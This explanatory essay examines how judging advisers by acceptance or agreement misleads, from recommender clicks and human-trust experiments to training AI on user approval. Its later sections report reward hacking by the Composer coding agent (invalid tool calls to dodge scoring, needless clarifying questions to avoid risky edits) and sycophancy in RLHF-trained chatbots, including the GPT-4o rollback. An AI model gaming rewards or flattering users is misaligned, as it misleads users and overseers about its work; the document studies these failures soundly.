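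Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-door criterion*, later addressed some of these limits using the same logs. They searched for periods in which visits to a product varied independently of direct visits to the products recommended beside it, instead of looking for large shocks. This gave them thousands of cases from a more representative range of products. They estimated that 50% to 80% of clicks on recommendations would have happened anyway, depending on the product category.

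The newer method assumes that anything that makes people more likely both to visit the first product and to click through to the second also affects direct visits to the second. If some shoppers want a hat but would never search for one, the test can't detect their interest. The method also assumes that two opposing influences don't cancel out and make related traffic look independent.

The 50% to 80% range is probably safer to quote, although it comes from the same website and period as the first estimate. Amazon's recommendations and customers may have changed in the more than a decade since then. The estimates are better evidence that click counts can greatly overstate influence than they are of today's figure.

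### How the initial judgment entered each measure

The doctor's or shopper's initial judgment got into the three measures at different points, so they need different remedies.

| Case | What looked like success | How the initial judgment got in | What helps to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis dosing | Fewer deaths when the doctor's dose matched the policy's | The dose was the initial judgment, and doctors had based it on how ill the patient was | Comparing equally ill patients, and testing the measure on useless policies |
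| Epic Sepsis Model | High scores for patients who had sepsis | Doctors' orders became data for the model | Counting only predictions made before the first such order |
| Amazon | Clicks on recommended products | Shoppers' existing wishes influenced both the recommendations and the clicks | Finding periods when interest in the recommended product was steady, or withholding recommendations at random |

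Only the Amazon case involves acceptance in the strict sense, because shoppers saw the recommendations and clicked on them. In the dosing records, nobody had seen the policy's advice, so the advice could not have helped any patient. With the Epic model, the doctor had often made the decision before the model produced its score, which was too late for an early warning.

The remedies also differ in how much judgment they require. Orders are timestamped, so anyone with the hospital's records can repeat the Epic analysis with a different cut-off. Researchers have to infer steady interest in a hat from traffic. It is hardest to establish that patients were equally ill, because doctors may respond to signs that never enter the record, and no statistical test can confirm that the database includes everything that influenced the dose.

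## Why do people who cannot see outcomes reward agreement?

People who cannot see how decisions turn out often judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them, because they can check its advice only against their own view. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of an AI that helps a college choose its students. The college waits years to learn how the admitted students do and never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Meanwhile, its staff must decide how much to trust the AI. If they trust it more when it agrees with them, the AI's developers have a reason to make it agree.

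### Trusting a model that agrees

Lu and Yin tested this with 301 online workers, who read profiles of real people at speed-dating events and predicted whether each person wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Nobody told them which predictions were right.

In a pilot study, people had felt confident about the first 20 cases, and at least 80% of them had given the same answer to each. That majority answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in six. The model gave the majority answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Lu and Yin kept its accuracy at 70% in every group by making it contradict one wrong majority answer for each right one it contradicted. All participants then did the same 10 harder cases and saw the same predictions from the model, so any difference between groups in how much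 they relied on it had to come from the first 20.

Participants who had seen more agreement relied on the model more. Compared with the 40% group, the 100% group accepted the model's recommendations more often in the last 10 cases, by about a third of a standard deviation, and switched more often when the model disagreed with them, by about half a standard deviation. The pattern was similar whether the model was right or wrong. Participants who had seen more agreement also thought the model had been more accurate, although all three versions were equally accurate.

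For a typical participant, the model in the 100% group was close to an echoing adviser. It repeated all six of the majority's mistakes, so it couldn't have corrected any of them. The model in the 40% group was right in all six of those cases but wrong in six others where the majority was right, so it could have helped only people who could tell when to accept its answer over their own. Participants relied on it less, even though it was the only one of the two that could have helped.

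Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 new participants and told them, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate. The model had matched the majority in either 50% or 80% of those cases. This time, participants relied more on the more accurate model, and the level of agreement had no clear effect. Among participants told 80%, reliance was slightly lower when the model had agreed with them more, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

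Lu and Yin suggest that some participants also used the model's accuracy figure to judge their own accuracy. Someone who disagreed with the model in 10 of the 20 cases, and then learned that it had been right in 16, could have been right in at most 14, which is a good reason to defer to the model in future. Someone who disagreed with it in only four cases might have been right every time.

A third experiment varied how confident people were likely to feel when the model agreed with them and when it didn't. People relied on the model less when it contradicted them in cases where they felt confident, but only if they had also felt confident in the cases where it agreed with them. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure may overlook a warning sign. This result is less secure than the other two because the researchers excluded nearly a quarter of the 402 participants to even out how often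 each group agreed with the model. Montgomery and colleagues warn against selecting people this way, by something the experiment could have affected.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement can be a reasonable guide to an adviser's accuracy if the adviser and the person make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, the person is right with probability *p* and the adviser with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

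*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

A person who is right 70% of the time agrees with an 80%-accurate adviser 62% of the time and with a 60%-accurate one 54% of the time. The person agrees more often with the better adviser, but anyone who mistook these rates for accuracy would underrate both advisers.

People can judge advisers better by giving more weight to the cases where they feel sure of their own answer. In cases where the person is right 95% of the time, the same two advisers would agree with them 77% and 59% of the time, so the difference is much easier to notice. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this strategy the *agreement-in-confidence heuristic*.

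In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, then heard from one of four virtual advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the participants'. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half had no feedback on individual answers. Overall, participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent and were more influenced by them. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two halves, though they could have missed a difference with only 23 people in each. Even the group without feedback was measurably more influenced by the accurate advisers.

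Judging an adviser by agreement fails when the adviser shares the person's mistakes, because shared mistakes also count as agreement. An adviser that copied all of the person's answers would appear perfect.

In the second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because it agreed with about five in six of their wrong answers. Another agreed with about one in six of their wrong answers, so it was right 80% of the time but agreed with them 60% of the time. Participants who got no feedback rated the advisers who agreed more often as more competent, and their ratings did not detectably depend on accuracy. Accuracy had a small effect on how far the advice moved their answers, but agreement had a larger one.

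Feedback made accuracy matter much more, but participants still rated advisers who agreed with them somewhat higher. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, by contrast, agreement stopped having a clear effect once people knew the model's accuracy. One possible reason is that Lu and Yin gave people a single accuracy figure, while Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had to work out how accurate four advisers were from a tone that sounded after the participants' own mistakes.

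A third experiment tested the role of confidence more directly, with three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. The first agreed more when participants felt sure, the second agreed more when they felt unsure, and the third's agreement did not depend on their confidence. Participants without feedback rated the first adviser highest, though its lead over the second could be due to chance. Participants with feedback rated the first adviser lowest and preferred the second, whose advice overlapped less with what they already knew.

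Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who advise one another and learn whom to trust. When nobody received feedback, simulated people who shared a bias came to trust one another and distrust the rest. This did not happen when feedback was available.

### Agreement that raised confidence but not use

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found little sign that agreement with an algorithm makes people rely on it more. Homophily is the tendency to favour those who resemble oneself. In the study, 493 online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years. Participants first judged 15 cases, 10 of them hard. The researchers switched between two real models that were equally accurate overall but gave different predictions for the hard cases, so that the predictions each participant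 saw matched their own in nine, five or one of those 10 cases.

In the next 15 cases, participants accepted the algorithm's recommendations at about the same rate however often it had agreed with them before. Without feedback on outcomes, those who had seen medium agreement switched 9 percentage points more often than those who had seen low agreement, but the evidence was weak, and high agreement did not increase switching further. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the algorithm at both extremes, because it seemed redundant when it nearly always agreed and unreliable when it nearly always disagreed.

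Agreement made participants more confident in their own predictions, but only when they had no feedback. On a five-point scale, their confidence was 0.38 points higher with medium agreement than with low agreement, and another 0.17 points higher with high agreement. An algorithm that agrees with people could therefore make them more confident without changing their decisions.

Differences in design could explain why Fogliato and colleagues found no effect of agreement when Lu and Yin's first experiment did, but nobody has tested these differences side by side. Lu and Yin varied agreement in cases where people felt confident, which is when the agreement-in-confidence heuristic gives it the most weight. Fogliato and colleagues varied it in hard cases, where participants were right only 45% of the time. Because that is worse than a coin toss, agreeing with them was no sign of competence. Participants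 were also told that the model's probabilities were *well calibrated*, meaning that when it gives a 70% chance of rearrest, about 70% of such people are rearrested. They therefore had some information about the model's quality besides agreement, and such information was enough to remove the effect in Lu and Yin's second experiment. Fogliato and colleagues also think people may not extend to algorithms the trust they give to like-minded people.

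### Paying for closeness to the manager's opinion

Economists have studied how workers respond to *subjective performance evaluation*, in which a manager can judge their work only by opinion. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) analyses a version in which a firm can't observe how hard a worker tries or how well a project does, so it can't write either into a contract. The firm and the worker each form only a private opinion of the result.

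Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their manager's opinion when the manager judges their work against that opinion. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* restates the basic model in plain terms. A manager needs to estimate some number and has a rough idea of it. A worker can get a better estimate by investigating, but this takes effort that the manager can't see. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the manager can only compare the worker's estimate with their own.

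Paying the worker for being close to the manager's estimate can encourage careful work. Both estimates tend to lie near the truth, so a worker who investigates carefully will usually end up closer to the manager's estimate than one who guesses. But if the worker can also find out what the manager thinks, they can earn more by shading their report towards the manager's opinion. The same problem arises if the manager compares workers with one another, because each gains by finding out what the others will report.

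### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know *X*, the amount by which next year's sales will differ from the usual level. *X* has mean 0 and variance 1. (*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean.) The evaluator's own estimate is *B*, and the adviser gets two pieces of information:

- *B* = *X* + noise, the evaluator's estimate
- *S* = *X* + noise, what the adviser learns by investigating
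- *T* = *B* + noise, the adviser's glimpse of the evaluator's estimate

The noise terms are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator pays more the smaller the squared distance between the report and *B*.

Without the glimpse, the adviser reports honestly. The best estimate of *X* from *S* alone is 0.5*S*, which is also the best guess at *B* because the adviser knows nothing about the evaluator's error.

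When the adviser has the glimpse, its best estimate of *X* differs from the report that best matches *B*. To find the best weights *s* and *t* for *S* and *T*, the adviser makes the remaining error uncorrelated with both. For estimating *X*, this gives 2*s* + *t* = 1 and *s* + 3*t* = 1, so the best estimate is 0.4*S* + 0.2*T*. For matching *B*, the second equation becomes *s* + 3*t* = 2, and the best report is 0.2*S* + 0.6*T*. The adviser should give its own findings twice the weight of the glimpse, but it is rewarded most for giving the glimpse three times the weight of its findings.

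If *S* is 2 and *T* is −1, for example, the adviser's best estimate is that sales will rise by 0.6, but the adviser is rewarded most for reporting that they will fall by 0.2.

The next table shows what happens as the glimpse becomes clearer. The third column is the reward for investigating, measured by how much knowing *S* reduces the average squared gap between the report and *B*. The last column is the average squared error in the evaluator's final estimate of *X*, assuming the evaluator knows how the adviser arrived at the report and combines the report with *B* as well as possible. Without an adviser, that error would be 0.50.

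| Adviser's glimpse of *B* | Best-paid report | Reward for investigating | Evaluator's final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5*S* | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Noise variance 4 | 0.36*S* + 0.27*T* | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Noise variance 1 | 0.2*S* + 0.6*T* | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Perfect | *B* | 0 | 0.50 |

The adviser cuts the evaluator's error by a third when it has no glimpse of *B*, but by only about 5% with the glimpse in the original example. An adviser that sees *B* perfectly becomes an echoing adviser, earns the maximum and has no reason to investigate. A language model can be close to this position when users state their opinion in the prompt.

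The example also shows why weaker incentives can be better. If the evaluator paid a flat wage instead, the adviser would gain nothing by investigating carefully, so the variance of the noise in *S* might rise from 1 to 9. But the adviser would also gain nothing by slanting the report toward *B*, and might pass *S* on unchanged. The evaluator's final error would then be about 0.47, slightly lower than with the careful adviser who earns more for matching *B*. If the variance rose by less, the error would be lower still. Prendergast concludes that firms may choose to do without incentive pay to keep workers honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralized.

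In reply, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that firms can secure both effort and honesty with a well-designed contract, which they call an *integrity contract*. In the example, the evaluator could ask for *S* and *T* separately, calculate 0.2*S* + 0.6*T* and pay according to how close the result is to *B*. The adviser could then earn the most without distorting *S*, and the evaluator could use *S* undistorted.

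But this solution is fragile. The adviser would earn the same by reporting any other pair of numbers with the same total, so it has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. The evaluator must also know how noisy each piece of information is. Since investigating still closes only 0.07 of the gap, the evaluator would have to make pay about seven times as sensitive to that gap to motivate as much effort as without the glimpse.

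A simpler remedy is for evaluators to withhold their opinions until the adviser has reported. Overcoming Bias objects that bosses surrounded by yes-men usually let everyone know what they think, which the model doesn't explain. It suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Both suggestions are speculative, but if the second is right, an evaluator may want agreement more than a good estimate of *X*.

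### Reputation without a contract

Advisers can have a reason to conform even if nobody pays them to agree. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model readers who want accurate news but are unsure which outlets provide it. These readers reasonably judge an outlet to be better when its reports match what they already believe. Outlets that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards those beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

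Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim about a foreign war is true, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the paper is good rises from 50% to 60% if it reports that the claim is true, and falls to 34% if it reports that the claim is false. A good paper that has evidence against the claim would therefore damage its reputation by reporting that evidence.

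The result changes if the reader learns the truth. The chance that the newspaper is a good one is then 64% if it was right and 17% if it was wrong, whatever the reader believed beforehand. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias when readers get independent evidence of what happened. Almost nobody accuses news outlets of slanting weather forecasts, for example. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) contrasts weather forecasts and sports scores, which readers can soon check, with foreign wars, where the truth may take years to emerge.

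In Prendergast's model, a firm can weaken the pressure to conform by changing how it pays its workers. The media outlets in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model have no such contract to change, because their customers are free to go elsewhere. A company that sells AI advice to the public is in much the same position as these outlets when its customers can't check the advice.

### Blame for the changes people notice

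Advisers also have a reason to agree with decision-makers if people notice the harm advisers do more often than the good. Lehner and Yeo illustrate this with the cancer clinic from their counterfactual outcomes matrix. They first value each diagnosis from the clinic's point of view, at 2 for finding a cancer, −10 for missing one, −1 for a false alarm and 1 for correctly clearing a patient. The average value per patient is 0.40 with the AI and 0.18 without it.

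People also assign credit and blame for the diagnoses that the AI changed. A missed cancer often leads to a formal review, which may conclude that the clinician would have found it without the AI and was wrong to defer to it. A malpractice suit may follow. When the AI helps a clinician find a cancer, there is little reason to review the case, so hardly anyone learns that the AI made the difference.

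| What the AI changed | Patients per 1,000 | Chance that anyone notices | Credit or blame if noticed | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a cancer | 25 | 1% | +5 | +1.25 |
| Missed a cancer | 10 | 80% | −30 | −240 |
| Caused a false alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 | −14 |
| Avoided a false alarm | 90 | 1% | +5 | +4.5 |

The total is −248 per 1,000 patients, or about −0.25 each, which reduces the value of using the AI from 0.40 to 0.15. This is less than the 0.18 the clinic would get without it, so a manager who counts credit and blame would reject an AI that helps patients. An echoing adviser would change no diagnoses and attract no blame, so it would score 0.18, higher than the useful AI.

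Lehner and Yeo chose these numbers for illustration, and the ranking depends heavily on which changes people notice. If people noticed 70% of the cancers missed because of the AI, instead of 80%, using the AI would rank slightly above not using it. If they noticed all four kinds of change equally often, the AI would get more credit than blame, even with the penalty for a missed cancer still at −30.

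Lehner and Yeo's simulations suggest that this problem can be worst for the AI systems that help most. An AI that often differs from clinicians has more chances to correct them, but it causes more of the mistakes that people notice. In one simulation, the AI settled every case in which it was confident, about 65% of the total. As its judgments differed more from the clinicians', patients gained more, but the clinic did worse once blame was included. When Lehner and Yeo stopped the AI from clearing patients on its own, almost all of the net blame disappeared, and patients kept about 85% of the largest gain.

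Another remedy is to make the helpful changes easier to see. Lehner and Yeo consider a parole board that replaces its algorithm for predicting reoffending with a more accurate one. If the new algorithm leads the board to release someone who commits a serious crime, reporters may discover that the old one would have advised against the release. If the new algorithm keeps a dangerous person in prison whom the old one would have released, no crime takes place and nobody hears about the case. Lehner and Yeo suggest giving the board both algorithms' recommendations for a time, so that when someone commits a crime after release, people can also discover cases where only the new algorithm advised against parole.

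## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for being accepted or approved?

The model learns to produce whatever people tend to accept or approve of, which can include repeating what they already think. Companies have trained coding models on whether users accept suggested code, and chatbots on whether users like the answers. Both kinds of reward have improved the products in some ways, but they have also taught models unwanted habits, such as saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

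### Rewarding accepted code

Many code editors guess what a programmer will type next and show the guess in grey. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. Cursor, an AI code editor, makes these guesses with a model called Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company behind Cursor trained a new version of the model in 2025 on users' responses.

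In their simplified description, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore earns the most by making a suggestion when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it and staying silent otherwise. The real reward is more complicated and also takes account of how long the suggestion is.

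The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That is a benefit because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but neither figure measures what programmers would have typed anyway.

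This matters less for code suggestions than for a drug recommendation, which adds nothing if the doctor has already chosen that drug. Suggesting the line a programmer is about to type can save the effort of typing it. Autocomplete is meant partly to predict the user, and an adviser that only repeats what a person would have chosen can be useful if it is faster than the person. But the benefit is then the time saved, which a count of accepted suggestions doesn't measure.

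### Acceptance and time saved

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) defines the utility of a code suggestion as the time it saves compared with not showing it. This is the time the programmer would have spent writing the code without the suggestion, minus any time spent waiting for the suggestion, checking it, and then either editing it after accepting it or writing the code after rejecting it.

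The table applies this definition to three invented suggestions, assuming no waiting time. The last column shows the expected reward under Cursor's simplified rule.

| Suggestion | Time to write / check / edit | Chance of acceptance | Expected time saved | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 1 s / 0.5 s / 0 s | 90% | 0.4 s | 0.65 |
| Ten-line function | 120 s / 15 s / 30 s | 30% | 12 s | 0.05 |
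| Riskier ten-line function | 120 s / 15 s / 30 s | 20% | 3 s | −0.05 |

The bracket earns 13 times as much reward as the first function but saves one-thirtieth as much time. A model trained on this reward would not show the riskier function, even though that function would save more time than the bracket. Rewarding longer suggestions more, as Cursor does in some form, should reduce the problem.

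Mozannar and colleagues wanted to estimate time saved directly but couldn't. They had records of 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot, another code-suggestion tool. Their best attempt to predict how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion was little better than guessing the median every time. So they predicted whether the programmer would accept a suggestion instead, and used that prediction to decide which suggestions to hide.

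Hiding suggestions can raise the acceptance rate even when programmers lose some they would have used. In one version of the test, the system would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had accepted 8.7%. Since they had accepted 22.5% of all suggestions, about a fifth of the accepted ones would have disappeared, yet the acceptance rate among the rest would have risen to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues report 45.6%, which they expect is too high. Whether programmers would have been better off depends on whether the hidden suggestions would have taken more time than they saved.

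The researchers also tested using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every point, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the complete answer. A model trained on the Copilot records then ranked these fragments by how likely a programmer was to accept them. Every fragment was the start of a correct solution, so the complete solution would usually have been the most useful.

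When the model was given only a description of the problem, the fragments it ranked highest were spread almost evenly across all lengths. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, its top-ranked fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, compared with about 33 for an even spread. For at least 40 problems, it ranked the first token highest. A programmer is more likely to agree with the start of a suggestion than with all of it, so maximizing acceptance favours offering code in small pieces.

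Mozannar and colleagues note that their model learned only from suggestions Copilot had shown, which may have been short. The way they represented code for the model may also have biased the ranking. No programmer saw these fragments, and nobody trained a suggestion model to maximize the scores, so the test shows a risk rather than an effect on an actual product.

GitHub later reported a similar concern about Copilot in *The road to better completions*. The company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other targets, including the number of characters that users accept and keep, which rose by 20% with a new model. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead padded its suggestions with too many comments.

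Counting the characters that programmers keep is an improvement, because it gives no credit for code that they accept and then delete. But it still gives full credit for a long passage that the programmer was about to type anyway, and almost none for a one-character correction that prevents a bug.

There is some evidence behind the popularity of acceptance rates. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users to their usage records. Acceptance rate predicted how productive people felt better than any other single measure, including how much accepted code survived unchanged. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. How productive people felt may also be a poor guide to how much time they saved.

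A company can also select for acceptance without rewarding any model for it, by training many models and keeping the ones whose suggestions users accept most. For a newer Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub used a large AI model to grade suggestions during training. It then compared candidate models partly by how often users accepted or hid their suggestions, and released only those that did well. The November release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, which is close to Cursor's result.

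### An agent that avoided risky work

Cursor also makes Composer, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trained it in 2026 on the responses of people using it for real work. The company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and checks it for obvious regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

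In a comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures are more demanding than whether someone pressed Tab, since a user who keeps an edit has usually had a chance to see whether it works. But users may also keep an edit because it does what they asked, even if they asked for the wrong thing.

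Composer also found two ways to earn more reward without doing better work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One involved tool calls, the requests Composer must format correctly to read a file or run a command. The company originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail, and the failures never counted against it. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

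The second habit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer could not lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when an instruction is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. The company noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall, and it changed the reward.

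Both habits exploited the rules for which cases count. An adviser judged only on accepted recommendations could do the same, because its rejected advice isn't scored. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get work done will notice when a model cheats. That is probably true of an agent that keeps asking questions. But users are less likely to complain about an agent that competently carries out their mistaken plan, since it has done what they wanted.

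### How training amplifies agreement in chatbots

Chatbots usually have no equivalent of the Tab key, so developers train them on what people say they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, while limiting how much it changes from its starting version.

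If people prefer answers that agree with the user, this process can produce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse the user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when this happens. They analyse an idealized form of RLHF in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*βr*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score, *β* measures how strongly training favours high scores, and exp is the exponential function, which grows ever faster as its input increases.

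Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the starting model endorses it in some answers and corrects it in others. Let *A* be 1 for an endorsement and 0 for a correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the share of endorsements by

Cov(*A*, exp(*βr*)) ÷ average of exp(*βr*),

where both quantities are calculated over the starting model's answers. Cov stands for *covariance*, which is positive when two things tend to be high together. The average in the denominator is always positive. Training therefore makes the model endorse the claim more often exactly when its endorsements tend to have higher values of exp(*βr*) than its corrections do.

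When *β* is small, exp(*βr*) is close to 1 + *βr*, so agreement rises if endorsements score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the *mean reward gap*. When *β* is large, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the averages.

The next table shows an invented example in which the starting model endorses the false claim 30% of the time and every endorsement scores 1. In the middle column, every correction scores 0. In the last column, 5% of corrections are excellent and score 4, while the rest score 0.

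| Training strength (*β*) | Endorsements if all corrections score 0 | Endorsements if 5% of corrections score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 35% |
| 1 | 54% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 2% |

Endorsements have the higher average score in both columns, so weak training increases agreement in both. In the last column, stronger training favors the excellent corrections, and agreement almost disappears. The opposite can also happen if a few endorsements score extremely well. A developer who checks only the average scores could therefore mispredict the effect of a long training run.

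The size of the effect also depends on how unsure the model was before training. If it endorsed the claim only 1% of the time, training at *β* = 1 with the scores in the middle column would raise that to less than 3%. In this idealized account, training can make an answer more common only if the model already gives it sometimes.

### Where the tilt towards agreement comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the people who compared the answers. Only comparisons between an endorsement and a correction can create the gap. If the reward model fits people's choices perfectly, the gap is positive exactly when the average *log-odds* of choosing the endorsement are positive. Log-odds are zero for an even split and become very large, in either the positive or negative direction, when people nearly always choose one side.

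Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones. Suppose that people choose the endorsement 60% of the time in 90% of such comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where almost everybody recognizes the mistake. They choose the endorsement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model would favour corrections.

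The researchers tested how often three public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used trivia and other factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Correction had the higher average score for most prompts, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%, and training on those prompts would push a chatbot towards endorsing the user's mistake.

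These reward models are small compared with the ones leading companies probably use. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style rather than for agreement. Not every prompt contained a real mistake. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how answers change when they are selected more strongly for reward. They used *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As *N* increased, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often for prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often for prompts where it favoured correction. This is partly expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. But the answers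 came from a different language model than those used to measure the gap, so the tilt was not just a feature of one set of responses. In a separate comparison, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that training will produce more sycophancy when users rate answers to their own prompts than when other people rate them. Someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that affirms it, whereas an independent rater often won't hold that belief. This is plausible, and if true it would make ratings from a chatbot's own users especially risky, but the researchers present it as a conjecture and did not test it.

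### Penalizing agreement

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. If *m*₁ is the average of exp(*βr*) among endorsements and *m*₀ is the average among corrections, the penalty is

ln(*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀) ÷ *β*,

or zero if that is negative. In the middle column of the last table, the penalty is always 1, which brings endorsements down to the same score as corrections. They prove that among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty produces the one closest to ordinary RLHF. The model would keep most of what it learned from people's preferences, but it would also go on endorsing the false claim 30% of the time, as it did before training.

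The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. People often imply a view without stating it, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. Training would also push the model towards endorsements that the detector misses. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so developers must also know whether the user is wrong. This is easy for trivia questions but hard for many other questions people ask chatbots. If a detector treated true claims as false, the penalty would teach the model to contradict people who were right.

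*One Bias After Another* (2026) gives a reason to expect such trade-offs. When users suggested wrong answers, every reward model in the study preferred the user's answer more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time. When the researchers adjusted the reward models' internal activity to remove this bias, they could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but they have not tested whether their own penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

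### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

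The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

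User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks did not test specifically for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. If a model has learned to please users, their approval is a poor test of whether it has become too eager to please.

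OpenAI has the best information about what happened, and its account is unflattering enough to be credible. But the account doesn't report the effect of removing only the thumbs-up reward, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta experiment that better isolates the effect of users' approval. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, and they differed only in how much weight the heart prediction had. The researchers randomly assigned users to each version.

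| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | about −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | about −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also ended conversations too early, because people often leave a heart when saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

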